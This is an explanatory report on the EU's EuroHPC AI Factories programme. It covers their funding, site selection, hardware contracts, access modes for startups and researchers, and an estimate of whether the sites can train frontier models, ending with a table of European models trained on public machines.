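# The EuroHPC AI Factories: Europe's Public Computing Programme for AI

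## From scientific supercomputers to nineteen AI Factories, 2018 to 2025

The EuroHPC AI Factories are 19 computing centres in 16 member states of the European Union. Startups, small firms and researchers can apply there for free time on supercomputers suited to artificial intelligence (AI), and for training and expert help. The EU and the host countries fund the centres through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC, or EuroHPC JU), an EU body that buys supercomputers and allocates time on them. EuroHPC picked the sites in three rounds between December 2024 and October 2025. Until then it had mostly built machines for science, and many of the distinctive features of the AI Factories, such as who owns the hardware and how users get access, carry over from that work.

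### Shared machines and who gets to use them

A Council regulation created EuroHPC in 2018, and a second one, Regulation 2021/1173, has been its legal basis since 2021. EuroHPC is a joint undertaking, a legal entity separate from the European Commission. Its members are the EU, a group of participating states (Norway and Türkiye as well as EU countries) and private members from industry and research. By October 2025 it had procured 11 supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU (2025), and three of them ranked among the world's ten most powerful: JUPITER in Germany, LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy.

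Each EuroHPC machine stands in a national computing centre or a university, called the hosting entity, which operates it under an agreement with EuroHPC. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards an EuroHPC initiative* (2024) sets the terms for AI machines. EuroHPC buys and owns the machine. The EU budget covers up to half of the purchase price and up to half of the running costs, and the host country, or the countries in a hosting consortium, must pay the rest. After five years at the earliest, EuroHPC can transfer the machine to its host in return for the residual value, sell it, or scrap it and split the cost.

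The EU's share of a supercomputer's computing time is proportional to its share of the total cost of ownership and cannot exceed 50%, so a country that pays 65% of that cost keeps 65% of the time.

Centres count that time in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one GPU used for one hour. A GPU, or AI accelerator, is a chip that does many calculations in parallel, and it is the main hardware for training and running AI models. A site that kept 1,000 GPUs busy all year would provide 8.76 million GPU hours, of which EuroHPC could award at most 4.38 million to users from anywhere in Europe.

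A new chip does more work in an hour than an old one, so engineers measure the work in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The total FLOP used in training measures how much computing went into a model, while FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. JUPITER is Europe's first exascale computer, meaning it can perform at least 10^18 of these operations per second.

To use a shared scientific supercomputer, a team first writes a project proposal. If the proposal succeeds, the team receives a budget of hours that expires after a set period, and each calculation waits in a queue until enough of the machine is free. Customers of a commercial cloud, by contrast, rent servers by the hour and keep them for as long as they pay. The supercomputer arrangement suits training (building a model from data) fairly well, because training is a long calculation with an end. It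 is poorly suited to inference (running the finished model for its users), because a firm with paying customers needs computers that respond at any hour. In *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories*, Kyosovska and Renda (2025) of the Brussels think tank CEPS describe access to the AI Factories as project-based and time-bound. They recommend something more flexible for the AI Gigafactories, the much larger sites that the EU is planning with industry.

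### How AI became part of EuroHPC's job

On 13 September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced in her State of the Union address that European AI startups would get access to the EU's supercomputers to train their models. EuroHPC's founding rules set six objectives, none of them about AI, and gave it no legal basis for offering computing power and support designed around AI training.

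The Commission proposed a change on 24 January 2024 as part of the AI innovation package, a set of measures for AI startups and small firms. The Council adopted it on 17 June, after the European Parliament had given its opinion. It took effect on 9 July 2024 (EuroHPC JU, 2024).

The amendment gave EuroHPC a seventh objective, to develop and operate AI Factories. Legally, an AI Factory combines an AI-optimised supercomputer, or an AI section of a general one, with a data centre, dedicated access, support services and staff who can teach others to use the system. Startups and small firms have their own access conditions, and only projects for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with EU values are eligible.

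The drafters defined an AI-optimised supercomputer as one designed primarily for training large, general-purpose models. But thirteen months later, the European Commission's *Proposal on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) stated that even the best-equipped AI Factories, with up to 25,000 advanced processors, would be able to develop only middle-range models.

A country could get an AI Factory by any of these routes:

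- **New machine.** EuroHPC buys an AI-optimised supercomputer, with the EU paying up to half.
- **Upgrade.** EuroHPC adds AI hardware to a supercomputer that it already owns or co-owns. The EU pays the same percentage as it did for the original machine, scaled down for the years of life the machine has left.
- **Attached factory.** An existing hosting entity builds the AI services around a EuroHPC machine it already has or is about to receive. It must show that the machine is powerful enough to train large general-purpose models.

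EuroHPC opened two calls for expressions of interest in September 2024, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025). Countries that missed the first deadline could apply by 1 February or 30 June 2025.

### The three rounds

EUbusiness' *EU selects 7 consortia to set up AI factories* (2024) lists the first seven winners, and the Austrian research portal era.gv.at's *EuroHPC JU selects 6 additional AI Factories* (2025) gives the routes for the six selected in March. The table adds the March hosts, from Kyosovska and Renda's survey, and the October sites, from EuroHPC's announcement.

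| Round | Country | Project | Host | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | Finland | LUMI AIF | CSC, Kajaani | New machine |
| | Germany | HammerHAI | University of Stuttgart | New machine |
| | Greece | Pharos | GRNET, Athens | Attached to DAEDALUS, then under construction |
| | Italy | IT4LIA | CINECA, Bologna | New machine |
| | Luxembourg | Meluxina-AI | LuxProvide, Bissen | New machine |
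| | Spain | BSC AIF | Barcelona Supercomputing Centre | Upgrade of MareNostrum 5 |
| | Sweden | MIMER | Linköping University | New machine |
| 12 March 2025 | Austria | AI:AT | Advanced Computing Austria and AIT, Vienna | New machine |
| | Bulgaria | BRAIN++ | Sofia Tech Park | New machine |
| | France | AI Factory France | GENCI and CEA, Bruyères-le-Châtel | Attached to Alice Recoque, a planned exascale machine |
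| | Germany | JAIF | Forschungszentrum Jülich | Attached to JUPITER |
| | Poland | PIAST | National hub in Poznań | New machine |
| | Slovenia | SLAIF | SLING consortium | New machine |
| 10 October 2025 | Czechia | CZAI | VSB–Technical University of Ostrava | New machine |
| | Lithuania | LitAI | Vilnius University | New machine |
| | Netherlands | NLAIF | AIFNL Foundation | New machine |
| | Poland | Gaia | Cyfronet AGH | New machine |
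| | Romania | RO AI Factory | ICI Bucharest | New machine |
| | Spain | 1HealthAI | Galicia Supercomputing Center | New machine |

Fifteen of the 19 sites chose a new machine, so their selection dates mark the start of a purchase. Deliveries are due in 2026 and later. Four sites (Barcelona, Kajaani, Jülich and Galicia) also get an experimental platform for testing new kinds of models and applications.

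Several countries began as junior partners in AI Factories hosted by other countries. In the first round, Portugal, Romania and Türkiye joined the Barcelona consortium, Austria and Slovenia joined the Italian one, and Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland joined the Finnish one. Within ten months, Austria, Slovenia, Poland, Czechia and Romania had won their own sites. The rules favour hosting, because a host has its own centre and keeps at least half of the computing hours, whereas a partner shares one machine with the rest of its consortium.

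EuroHPC created AI Factory Antennas for countries without a machine. These are national support offices whose users reach an AI Factory's computers remotely. Thirteen countries got one in October 2025, according to the European Commission's *EU announces AI Factories Antennas across Member States and partner countries* (2025). Seven are in the EU (Belgium, Cyprus, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Malta and Slovakia) and six are outside it (Iceland, Moldova, North Macedonia, Serbia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom). Each Antenna works with one or more of the factories. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* page lists Belgium and Hungary with Jülich, the United Kingdom with Stuttgart, and Switzerland with Finland, Italy and Sweden. Sites and Antennas together cover 23 of the 27 member states. Denmark, Estonia and Portugal take part through the Finnish and Spanish consortia, so Croatia is the only member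 state not on these lists.

### What the programme costs

The price of the first seven sites was €1.5 billion, half from the EU and half from national budgets. The EU's Digital Europe programme pays for the machines, and its research programme, Horizon Europe, pays for the services around them. According to the auditors, EuroHPC awarded the seven sites about €653 million from Digital Europe and €112 million from Horizon Europe, €765 million in all, about half of the €1.5 billion. About 85% of the EU's contribution was for infrastructure, and the rest was for the training and advice that are supposed to set an AI Factory apart from a plain supercomputer. EuroHPC did not give a sum when it announced the third round.

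A much larger figure, €10 billion, is often cited alongside the AI Factories. It is the total that the European Commission, the member states and associated countries will invest through EuroHPC between 2021 and 2027, according to the Commission's *Fabbriche di IA*, the Italian version of its page on the programme. The total covers supercomputers as well as AI Factories, including scientific machines that EuroHPC ordered before AI Factories existed in law, so dividing it by 19 does not give the average investment per factory.

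EuroHPC's founding regulation sets contribution targets totalling just over €7 billion for the 2021–2027 budget period. According to the auditors' figures, actual contributions were far below those targets at the end of 2024.

| Contributor | Target, 2021–2027 | Contributed by end of 2024 | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | €3,151 million | €915 million | 29% |
| Participating states | €2,989 million | €140 million | 5% |
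| Private members | €900 million | €2.8 million | under 1% |

The states' 5% figure understates their effort because the auditors leave out cash that governments pay directly to contractors. EuroHPC's financing rules limit private members' contributions by barring them from projects that Digital Europe funds. Those projects, which include the AI Factories, make up about 70% of EuroHPC's activities. The auditors expect EuroHPC to miss its €900 million target for private contributions unless the rules or the target change.

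The AI Factories slowed EuroHPC's spending. To pay for the first sites, EuroHPC cancelled other investments or postponed them until 2025–2027. In 2024 it committed only 22% of its Digital Europe investment budget, down from 89% the year before, and its cash surplus grew from €840.7 million to €904.7 million. EuroHPC took on its largest new task with plenty of cash but too few staff. Fourteen of the 39 extra posts that the Commission had granted it in 2021 were still vacant. The auditors gave the accounts a clean opinion.

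### The dispute over location

Publicly funded machines meant to help European AI companies might be expected to be located near them. Kyosovska and Renda tested this for the 13 sites of the first two rounds. They scored European regions from 0 to 100 on each of three measures: AI publications from 2021 to mid-2025, AI patents from 2021 to 2024, and venture capital invested in AI startups from 2021 to mid-2025. A region's total score is the sum of the three.

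Inner London ranked first, followed by the regions around Paris, Munich, Eindhoven and Stockholm. Only three of the 13 AI Factories are in the 20 leading regions: the French site south of Paris, Stuttgart, and Jülich, which belongs to the Cologne region. Bulgaria, Greece and Slovenia each have a factory but none of the leading regions.

The host regions look slightly stronger when measured by job advertisements. Kyosovska and Renda counted vacancies in 2023 and 2024 that asked for the most advanced AI skills. In six countries the host region had the highest demand, though one of the six is Luxembourg, which has only one region. Only the Paris region and Catalonia stood out among the six in absolute numbers. The host regions have rarely worked together, and those of the Italian, Polish and Slovenian sites share no AI patents with any other host region.

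Nine of the 13 sites already had a EuroHPC machine. When Kyosovska and Renda ranked regions by existing AI computing capacity and its energy efficiency, the match with the factories improved. They infer that efficient infrastructure mattered more in the selection than a lively AI scene. That is probably right, but the rules made it almost inevitable. Under the 2024 amendment, an AI machine must be located at a EuroHPC host or another supercomputing centre, and the extra selection criteria for AI machines include a nearby data centre, an experienced team and plans to support startups. These criteria do not include the strength of the local AI industry or the price of electricity.

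The other criticism concerns electricity prices. Kyosovska and Renda compared estimated power prices at the factory sites with those at computing hubs such as Northern Virginia and Dallas in the United States and Ulanqab in China. Only the Swedish site and, to some extent, the Finnish one came close to the hubs' prices. An efficient machine does not help much, because it uses less electricity but does not lower the local price per kilowatt-hour.

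As a rough illustration, a GPU that costs €30,000, including its share of the server and network, and runs for five years costs just under 70 cents an hour in hardware. If it draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, electricity that is €50 per megawatt-hour more expensive adds 7 cents an hour, about a tenth of the hardware cost. Users get their time free, so the EU and the host country pay the difference, and the same budget buys fewer GPU hours. This is a handicap, but it hardly justifies putting all 19 sites where electricity is cheapest. Kyosovska and Renda call for concentration only for the Gigafactories, which they would build in dedicated zones with new renewable power.

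There is also a reasonable case for spreading the sites out. Users reach a supercomputer over the network, and distance matters little for training large models. In the United States, the talent is in Silicon Valley, New York and Seattle, while many of the data centres are in Virginia, Texas and Iowa. Kyosovska and Renda accept that dispersal may be justified to give all Europeans a chance to use computing power. The funding rules also favour dispersal, because a host country has to pay at least half the cost, and a government is more willing to pay for a machine at home than for one abroad.

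The remote-access argument works for the hardware, but it is weaker for the advice, training and contacts that an AI Factory also provides, which a startup may well want nearby. Kyosovska and Renda ask the Commission to say whether it expects researchers to gather around the sites or log in from elsewhere. If it expects them to gather there, the map in their analysis is a serious objection. The October 2025 round, which came too late for their analysis, spread the network further. Czechia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania won four of its six sites, and none of these countries has a region among the leading 20.

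## Machines, access and users, 2025 to 2026

The first AI Factories opened in April 2025, before EuroHPC had ordered most of their machines. They started on supercomputers that EuroHPC had bought for science, and many still depend on them. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update*, a slide deck from January 2026, lists six sites that offer an older machine while they wait for a new one: Barcelona (MareNostrum 5), Bologna (Leonardo), Kajaani (LUMI), Luxembourg (MeluXina), Sofia (Discoverer) and Slovenia (Vega). Sites without a EuroHPC machine have to use machines elsewhere. Stuttgart offers test access to its partners' systems, and at least one Austrian customer has used Leonardo.

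### The machines in service

The largest machine is JUPITER in Jülich. It has roughly 24,000 NVIDIA GH200 modules, each combining a GPU with a conventional processor, according to Particle.news' *Jupiter, Europe's First Exascale-Class Supercomputer, Inaugurated in Jülich*. It came fifth in the November 2026 TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

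Leonardo has nearly 14,000 NVIDIA A100 GPUs, LUMI has nearly 12,000 AMD MI250Xs, and MareNostrum 5 has about 4,500 NVIDIA H100s. The A100 came out in 2020 and the MI250X in 2021, so most of the GPUs outside Jülich are old by AI standards. Two newer systems were inaugurated in 2026. LISA, an upgrade of Leonardo, was inaugurated in Bologna in June, and EuroHPC JU and the host of DAEDALUS inaugurated that system in Greece in October (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

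In January, EuroHPC counted 30,324 GPUs in its eight operational systems. Another 27,104 GH200 modules were about to enter service in JUPITER, DAEDALUS and Arrhenius, a mid-range Swedish machine. JUPITER holds about two-fifths of the combined total. AI Factory users share all these machines with scientists.

### Six contracts and a missed date

By the end of August 2026, EuroHPC had signed six contracts for AI Factory hardware, all for sites from the first selection round.

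| Signed in 2026 | Machine | Budget | GPUs | Timetable at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January | MareNostrum 5 upgrade, Spain | about €129 million | "Next-generation", model not named | Installation from early 2026 |
| 16 March | HammerHAI, Germany | €55 million | NVIDIA GB200 | In operation in second half of 2026 |
| 21 April | Mimer, Sweden | €29.8 million | Not named | Installation from 2026 |
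| 22 April | IT4LIA, Italy | €290 million | NVIDIA GB200 | No date |
| 22 July | MeluXina-AI, Luxembourg | €80 million | 1,008 NVIDIA GB200 | Installation from autumn 2026 |
| 31 August | LUMI-AI, Finland | €387.8 million | AMD MI430X | Open to users in 2027 |

The budgets add up to about €970 million and cover purchase, delivery, installation and maintenance. The EU pays half of each.

The original plan was faster. When EuroHPC selected the first seven sites in December 2024, the aim was to have all seven supercomputers operational during 2025 and 2026, according to the Swedish Research Council's *Sweden is establishing an AI factory with the support of EuroHPC JU* (2024). DAEDALUS, already under construction at the time, was inaugurated within that period. HammerHAI would also meet the target on the timetable that EuroHPC JU (2026) gave in March, but LUMI-AI will miss it. Luxembourg's machine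 is unlikely to meet it. LuxProvide's *MeluXina-AI* page had advertised a launch at the end of 2026, but the contract left only the last months of the year for installation.

Much of the delay came before EuroHPC ordered any hardware. It opened the six tenders between April 2025 and February 2026, four to fourteen months after it had picked the sites. Getting from tender to signature then took between five months (Luxembourg) and fifteen (Finland). One benefit of the wait is that later buyers get newer chips.

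Sites from the later rounds are further behind. Ten of the 15 planned new machines had no contract at the end of August 2026, including all six from the October 2025 round. Austria's machine, from the March 2025 round, should start operating in 2027, according to its co-host AIT.

The French AI Factory is waiting for Alice Recoque, which will be Europe's second exascale machine. Eviden, then a division of the French IT group Atos, won the contract to build it with the American chipmaker AMD in November 2025. Reuters' *France's Eviden to build new supercomputer with AMD in European AI push* (2025) put the cost at €554 million over five years and the start of construction at the end of 2026. EuroHPC now expects the machine in 2027.

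Only one of the six announcements, the one for MeluXina-AI, includes a chip count. EuroHPC JU (2026) lists 1,008 GPUs and an "AI peak performance" of over 20 exaflops (20 × 10^18 operations per second), or about 20 petaflops per GPU. Stuttgart and Bologna ordered the same GB200 design, with a peak of more than 15 exaflops for Stuttgart and, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), more than 160 for Bologna. If the suppliers all calculated their peaks the same way, Stuttgart is getting roughly 750 GPUs and Bologna roughly 8,000.

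HammerHAI's stated speed is 15 times JUPITER's one exaflop, although HammerHAI is the smaller machine, because the two figures are for numbers of different precision. JUPITER's is for the precise numbers that scientific simulations need, usually stored in 64 bits each. AI models tolerate much less precise numbers, and a GB200 reaches 20 petaflops only with 4-bit numbers. The type and number of chips are therefore a better guide for comparing machines than the exaflops in a press release.

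### LUMI-AI, the largest order

LUMI-AI will stand in a new data centre in Kajaani, in northern Finland, next to the present LUMI. EuroHPC opened the tender in May 2025 and later signed with Bull, formerly the supercomputer business of Atos. EuroHPC JU (2026) promises ten times the AI capacity of LUMI. Capacity for conventional scientific computing will be just under double LUMI's, according to Helenius (2026) in *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*.

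The two figures differ because GPU makers have put most of their recent effort into the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. AI performance has therefore grown many times faster than 64-bit performance. A climate modeller who moves to LUMI-AI can expect about twice the capacity, while a startup can get up to ten times as much if its AI model runs well at low precision.

EuroHPC pays half of the €387.8 million, about €194 million, and the six countries of the Finnish-led consortium share the other half. Norway contributes €20.4 million, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026), and Czechia €7.37 million, according to IT4Innovations' *Czech Republic Gains Access to One of Europe's Most Powerful Supercomputers* (2026). Those are roughly 5% and 2% of the contract. Norway's share will still provide more computing power and storage than the whole of Olivia,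 the country's most powerful supercomputer, which is a good argument for buying jointly.

The purchase is only partly European. The French state became Bull's sole owner on 31 March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*. Bull developed both the cooling and the server network in France, but the GPUs and the main processors are American.

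Helenius puts deployment in the second half of 2027. Even if Bull meets that date, Finland will have waited more than two and a half years between its selection and the machine's deployment.

### How a company gets computing time

Applicants must be established in an EU country or in one of the many countries associated with the EU's research or digital programmes, which include the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Israel, Türkiye, Ukraine and Tunisia. Companies apply through the industrial innovation track, which has three access modes, and researchers apply through a separate science track. EuroHPC runs both tracks through an online portal.

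| Mode | Intended users | Size of award | Decision | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Startups and small firms new to supercomputers | Small | Access within 2 working days | 1, 2 or 3 months |
| Fast Lane | Startups and small firms with some experience | Up to 50,000 GPU hours | 4 working days | 1, 2 or 3 months |
| Large Scale | Firms with large AI models and applications | Over 50,000 GPU hours | 10 working days | 3, 6 or 12 months |
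| AI for Science | Universities, research institutes, public bodies, firms in EU research projects | Set in node hours | Access within a month of the cut-off date | 6 months |

To apply for Playground, a firm fills in a short template, explaining why its project is relevant and choosing one machine. EuroHPC checks applications for eligibility and technical feasibility in order of arrival, and proposals do not compete with each other, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories*. The AI Factory that hosts the machine then helps the newcomer get started. Fast Lane is also first come, first served, but it is for firms that already have experience with supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*.

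Large Scale applicants compete for access, and a panel of experts evaluates their proposals after each cut-off date, usually twice a month. Companies with awards from the European Innovation Council's accelerator, the EU's startup fund, skip the evaluation and go to the front of the queue. The ten-day target comes from the call text in Granted AI's *Large Scale Access to AI factories*, and the possible durations come from the Bavarian innovation agency Bayern Innovativ.

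In the science track, outside experts review every proposal for excellence, impact and quality of implementation. EuroHPC JU (2025) set cut-off dates about every two months. All users, commercial or academic, must acknowledge the programme in related publications, contribute to its events and submit a final report.

These waits are short for public supercomputing. EuroHPC's peer review takes four months for an ordinary scientific project and six for the largest, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025).

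The top Fast Lane award of 50,000 GPU hours would keep 64 GPUs busy for about 33 days, or about 23 GPUs busy for the full three months. At an assumed cloud price of €2.50 per GPU hour, the award would be worth €125,000, a large sum for a young company. However, a cloud customer could also choose the chip and the starting date, whereas EuroHPC applicants are limited to what is available. EuroHPC warns on its call pages that high demand may make some parts of the machines unavailable, and advises applicants to choose another part if that happens.

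The 2025 policy also limits industry as a whole. Industrial innovation can take up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of computing time, and AI for science up to 25%. EuroHPC's share is at most half of a machine's time, so companies in this track can get no more than 15% of the total through EuroHPC. A site with 1,000 GPUs could give them about 1.3 million GPU hours a year, enough for 26 full Fast Lane awards. Host countries can add time from their own share. EuroHPC describes the new machines as designed primarily for startups and small firms, and a 30% ceiling would seem inconsistent with that purpose if it applied to those machines unchanged.

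Access in the industrial track is free for startups and small and medium-sized firms. Larger companies pay by use, according to LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*. There is no common European tariff. EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers* page, for example, refers questions about pay-per-use terms on JUPITER to the centre in Jülich.

### Who has used it

The broadest figure in EuroHPC's January 2026 slides covers 2,334 projects, which had received about 145 million node hours since December 2021. The total is a poor measure of AI Factory use because it starts more than three years before the factories opened and includes all the ordinary scientific projects. It also can't be converted into GPU hours, because a node is a single server and two-thirds of the nodes in EuroHPC's operational systems have no GPU. The total doesn't separate startups from universities or include the number of failed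 applications, so nobody can judge from it whether companies are using their 30%.

Individual sites report more about companies, but they mostly count contacts with them. The Swedish AI Factory supported more than 200 European companies in its first year, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). This support covers help with data, training courses and technical advice as well as access to computers, so the number of companies that ran anything on a GPU may be far smaller. In March 2026, 67 people from 28 companies were working in the Austrian factory's coworking hub.

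One user is Zenta Solutions, a spin-off from the Medical University of Vienna. In November 2025 it became the Austrian factory's first customer to gain access to Leonardo, according to the blog HumanXAI (2026). The factory had begun its pilot services four months earlier. In this case, at least, the intended route worked, and a small company got help in Vienna and computing time in Bologna.

EuroHPC JU's *User Forum Webinar* (2026) lists the two success stories EuroHPC chose for a November 2026 webinar on the AI Factory calls, one from the life sciences and one from atmospheric physics. The second was an Oxford University project that used machine learning in atmospheric models. Neither story came from manufacturing, finance or cybersecurity, which are among the programme's strategic sectors.

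### Research centres as startup hubs

Interface, a Berlin think tank, studied the consortia behind 13 of the factories in October 2025. It found that research bodies dominated them, that most were generalists and that their ties to investors were weak.

In its 2026 contract announcements, EuroHPC names computing centres, universities, research institutes and public agencies as partners in the Stuttgart, Bologna, Barcelona and Luxembourg consortia, but almost no companies and no venture capital funds. Barcelona's specialisms cover most of the economy: health, climate and agriculture, finance, law, energy, communications and media, and the public sector. Sweden's list is narrower and includes gaming, a national strength. Luxembourg's choice of finance, space, cybersecurity and the green economy also looks deliberate.

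A supercomputing centre could help startups find investors without having any in its consortium, and several sites have begun to build such links. Barcelona's startup accelerator, which offers computing time, mentoring and training, moved from a pilot into full operation in October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *Barcelona supercomputer opens AI tools to Spanish startups*). Startups can reach some of its services through Inception, the support programme of the chipmaker NVIDIA. Jülich has made a similar arrangement (Forschungszentrum Jülich, *JUPITER AI Factory Collaborates with NVIDIA to Support Startups and SMEs*).

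This helps the factories reach young companies, which they would have struggled to do alone, but it also makes them rely on their main chip supplier for customers as well as chips. In April 2026, EuroHPC also opened a call worth up to €12.5 million over three years for coordination between factories and Antennas (EuroHPC JU, 2026). These measures do not change who runs the factories, and Interface's criticism of the consortia still holds.

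### Supercomputers and clouds

Garcia Lopez and colleagues made a more technical criticism in September 2025, arguing that supercomputer software lacks the isolation, elasticity and ease of use of a commercial cloud.

Isolation means that customers on the same hardware cannot see or disturb one another's data and programs. This matters more to a company with patient records or a secret model than to an astronomer. Elasticity is the ability to add computers within minutes when demand rises and give them back when it falls, which a supercomputer's queue does not allow. Ease of use depends partly on habit. AI developers learn on cloud tools and have to adapt their software before it can run on a supercomputer.

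EuroHPC has answered this criticism mainly through the machines it buys. HammerHAI will have cloud-style software, so that developers can move their applications to it with little work. MeluXina-AI will rent out GPUs as a service to several customers at once and keep each customer's work in a separate software container. LUMI-AI will also separate its customers, and Mimer will have storage for sensitive data. All four machines were still on order or being installed when EuroHPC described them, so the criticism still applies to LUMI and Leonardo as they were in 2025.

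Some AI Factories are also moving into inference. HammerHAI already gives users access to language models running on its partners' existing systems. Its new machine and the one in Bologna will each have a section for inference, with accelerators from the Dutch company Axelera AI. But EuroHPC describes MeluXina-AI's purpose as training, testing and "pre-production deployment", the stage before serving paying customers.

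EuroHPC is also building a Federation Platform, meant to give users a single point of access to its separate machines. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* page announces a move to a new application platform, with the old one still taking proposals in the meantime. Shared access would spare users some paperwork, but it would not by itself let them adjust their computing capacity as demand changes, because a Playground or Fast Lane award is still for a single machine and lasts three months at most. Even a Large Scale award ends after a year, and a startup with a product to keep online must then apply again, pay the host's rates or move to a commercial cloud.

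## Can the AI Factories train frontier models?

A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose capabilities are at or near the best of its time. Two outside assessments, in 2024 and 2025, concluded that European companies were unlikely to be able to train one on EuroHPC's machines, which are smaller than the leading private clusters and serve many users at once. Later figures support both points and suggest that sharing the machines is the bigger obstacle.

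### The assessments of 2024 and 2025

In *Compute for Good*, written before EuroHPC had picked any AI Factories, Bas and Acelas (2024) judged EuroHPC unlikely to help European companies train frontier models, citing size, access and demand. Their employer, the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, advises Spanish-speaking countries on global risks.

Bas and Acelas compared the size of private clusters with that of JUPITER, which was still under construction. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had reportedly built a cluster with four times JUPITER's peak speed. Microsoft and Oracle were reportedly planning one with 17 times JUPITER's peak speed, and Meta expected to own the equivalent of 25 JUPITERs by the end of 2024. The argument about size has since become stronger. Interface's *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025) puts xAI's Colossus supercomputer in Memphis at 200,000 AI chips,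 against 24,000 in JUPITER. xAI had doubled its chips in about a year, from the 100,000 that Bas and Acelas counted.

The access argument also holds. In 2024, EuroHPC offered AI and data-intensive projects up to 20% of the time on its AI-capable machines, but Bas and Acelas doubted that this would change much, because EuroHPC's mission is to serve many users. Under the 2025 policy, companies can still get at most 15% of a machine's time through EuroHPC. Bas and Acelas also pointed to a limit of €400 million on computing investment per AI Factory. The largest order so far, LUMI-AI at €387.8 million, is just below that limit.

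Bas and Acelas's argument about demand has held up less well, because at least one ambitious developer wants both public and private computing. They expected Europe's leading developers to stay away because they already had private computing. Mistral used Microsoft's cloud, and Aleph Alpha had a data centre built with NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. But in June 2026 the Milan company Domyn won a year of EuroHPC computing time in a Commission competition. Two months later it raised about $1.1 billion, roughly 90% of it debt, to expand its own Colosseum supercomputer, according to *Milan's Domyn raises over $1bn Europe's largest AI round, mostly in debt* (Stanciuc, 2026).

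Interface concluded in October 2025 that the AI Factories can train "mid-sized" models. The Commission had used a similar phrase, "middle-range", three months earlier. Interface considered public research the AI Factories' main strength and expected businesses to make limited use of them beyond tasks such as prototyping and fine-tuning (adapting a finished model with extra data).

### The arithmetic of a training run

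Engineers estimate the computing that a training run needs with a simple rule:

**Training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training software calculates the correction. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so only the parameters active for that token count. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same rule.

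A cluster's supply follows from a second formula:

**Compute supplied = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Each of JUPITER's GH200 chips can perform at most 989 trillion (roughly 10^15) 16-bit operations per second, according to *Democratizing AI* (2025). Only part of that peak goes into useful training, a share called utilisation, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites utilisation of 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1, so 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run project. At that rate, one GPU hour supplies about 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP.

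| Computing time | FLOP supplied | Enough to train, for example |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 GPU hours, the largest Fast Lane award | 7 × 10^22 | 7 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens |
| All 24,000 JUPITER chips for 90 days | 7.5 × 10^25 | 400 billion parameters on 31 trillion tokens |
| 200,000 chips, as in Colossus, for 90 days | 6.2 × 10^26 | 2 trillion parameters on 52 trillion tokens |

Developers seldom publish how much compute they used to train their best models, so the size of their clusters is a useful guide to what they can train. On these assumptions, Colossus as it stood in 2025 could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 72 days. The same run would take about 600 days using all of JUPITER, and competitors would have moved on to newer models long before it finished.

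JUPITER could supply 10^25 FLOP in 12 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this amount poses systemic risk, and so puts extra duties on its developer. But the threshold is only a fiftieth of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a model can exceed it and still be far from the frontier.

The 40% utilisation figure may be too high. The *Beam* developers reached 21% on NVIDIA's newer B300 chips, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. At 20%, JUPITER would need 1,200 days for the 5 × 10^26 run. Training in 8-bit numbers would shorten the run, because a GH200 processes them twice as fast as 16-bit numbers.

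Newer chips will also help. A B300 has a 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10^15 floating-point operations per second, more than double that of a GH200. If the GB200s on order for Bologna are about as fast as the B300, some 8,000 of them would give the site about three-quarters of JUPITER's AI speed with a third of the chips. But private developers buy the same chips, so this does little to narrow the gap with them.

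### What teams have actually trained

Several European teams have published enough detail to check the arithmetic. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes TildeOpen, which the Latvian language-technology company Tilde trained for 34 European languages. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a group of universities and companies presents a model that covers all 24 official EU languages. OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded consortium, released its first model in December 2026 and describes it in *Prelude 9B*. Domyn released a small model, Domyn Edge, in October 2026, according to 葉 (2026) in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*.

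The best comparison from outside EuroHPC is Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained on Alps, a public machine with the same type of chip as JUPITER. The model's figures come from *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano et al., 2025).

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Machine | GPU hours | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TildeOpen | 30 billion | 2 trillion | LUMI | 1.5 million | 3.6 × 10^23 |
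| EuroLLM-22B | 22.6 billion | 4 trillion | MareNostrum 5 | Not published | 5.4 × 10^23 |
| Domyn Edge | 4 billion | 13 trillion | Leonardo | Not published | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Prelude 9B | 9.1 billion | 10 trillion | Leonardo | About 1.2 million (estimate) | 5.5 × 10^23 |
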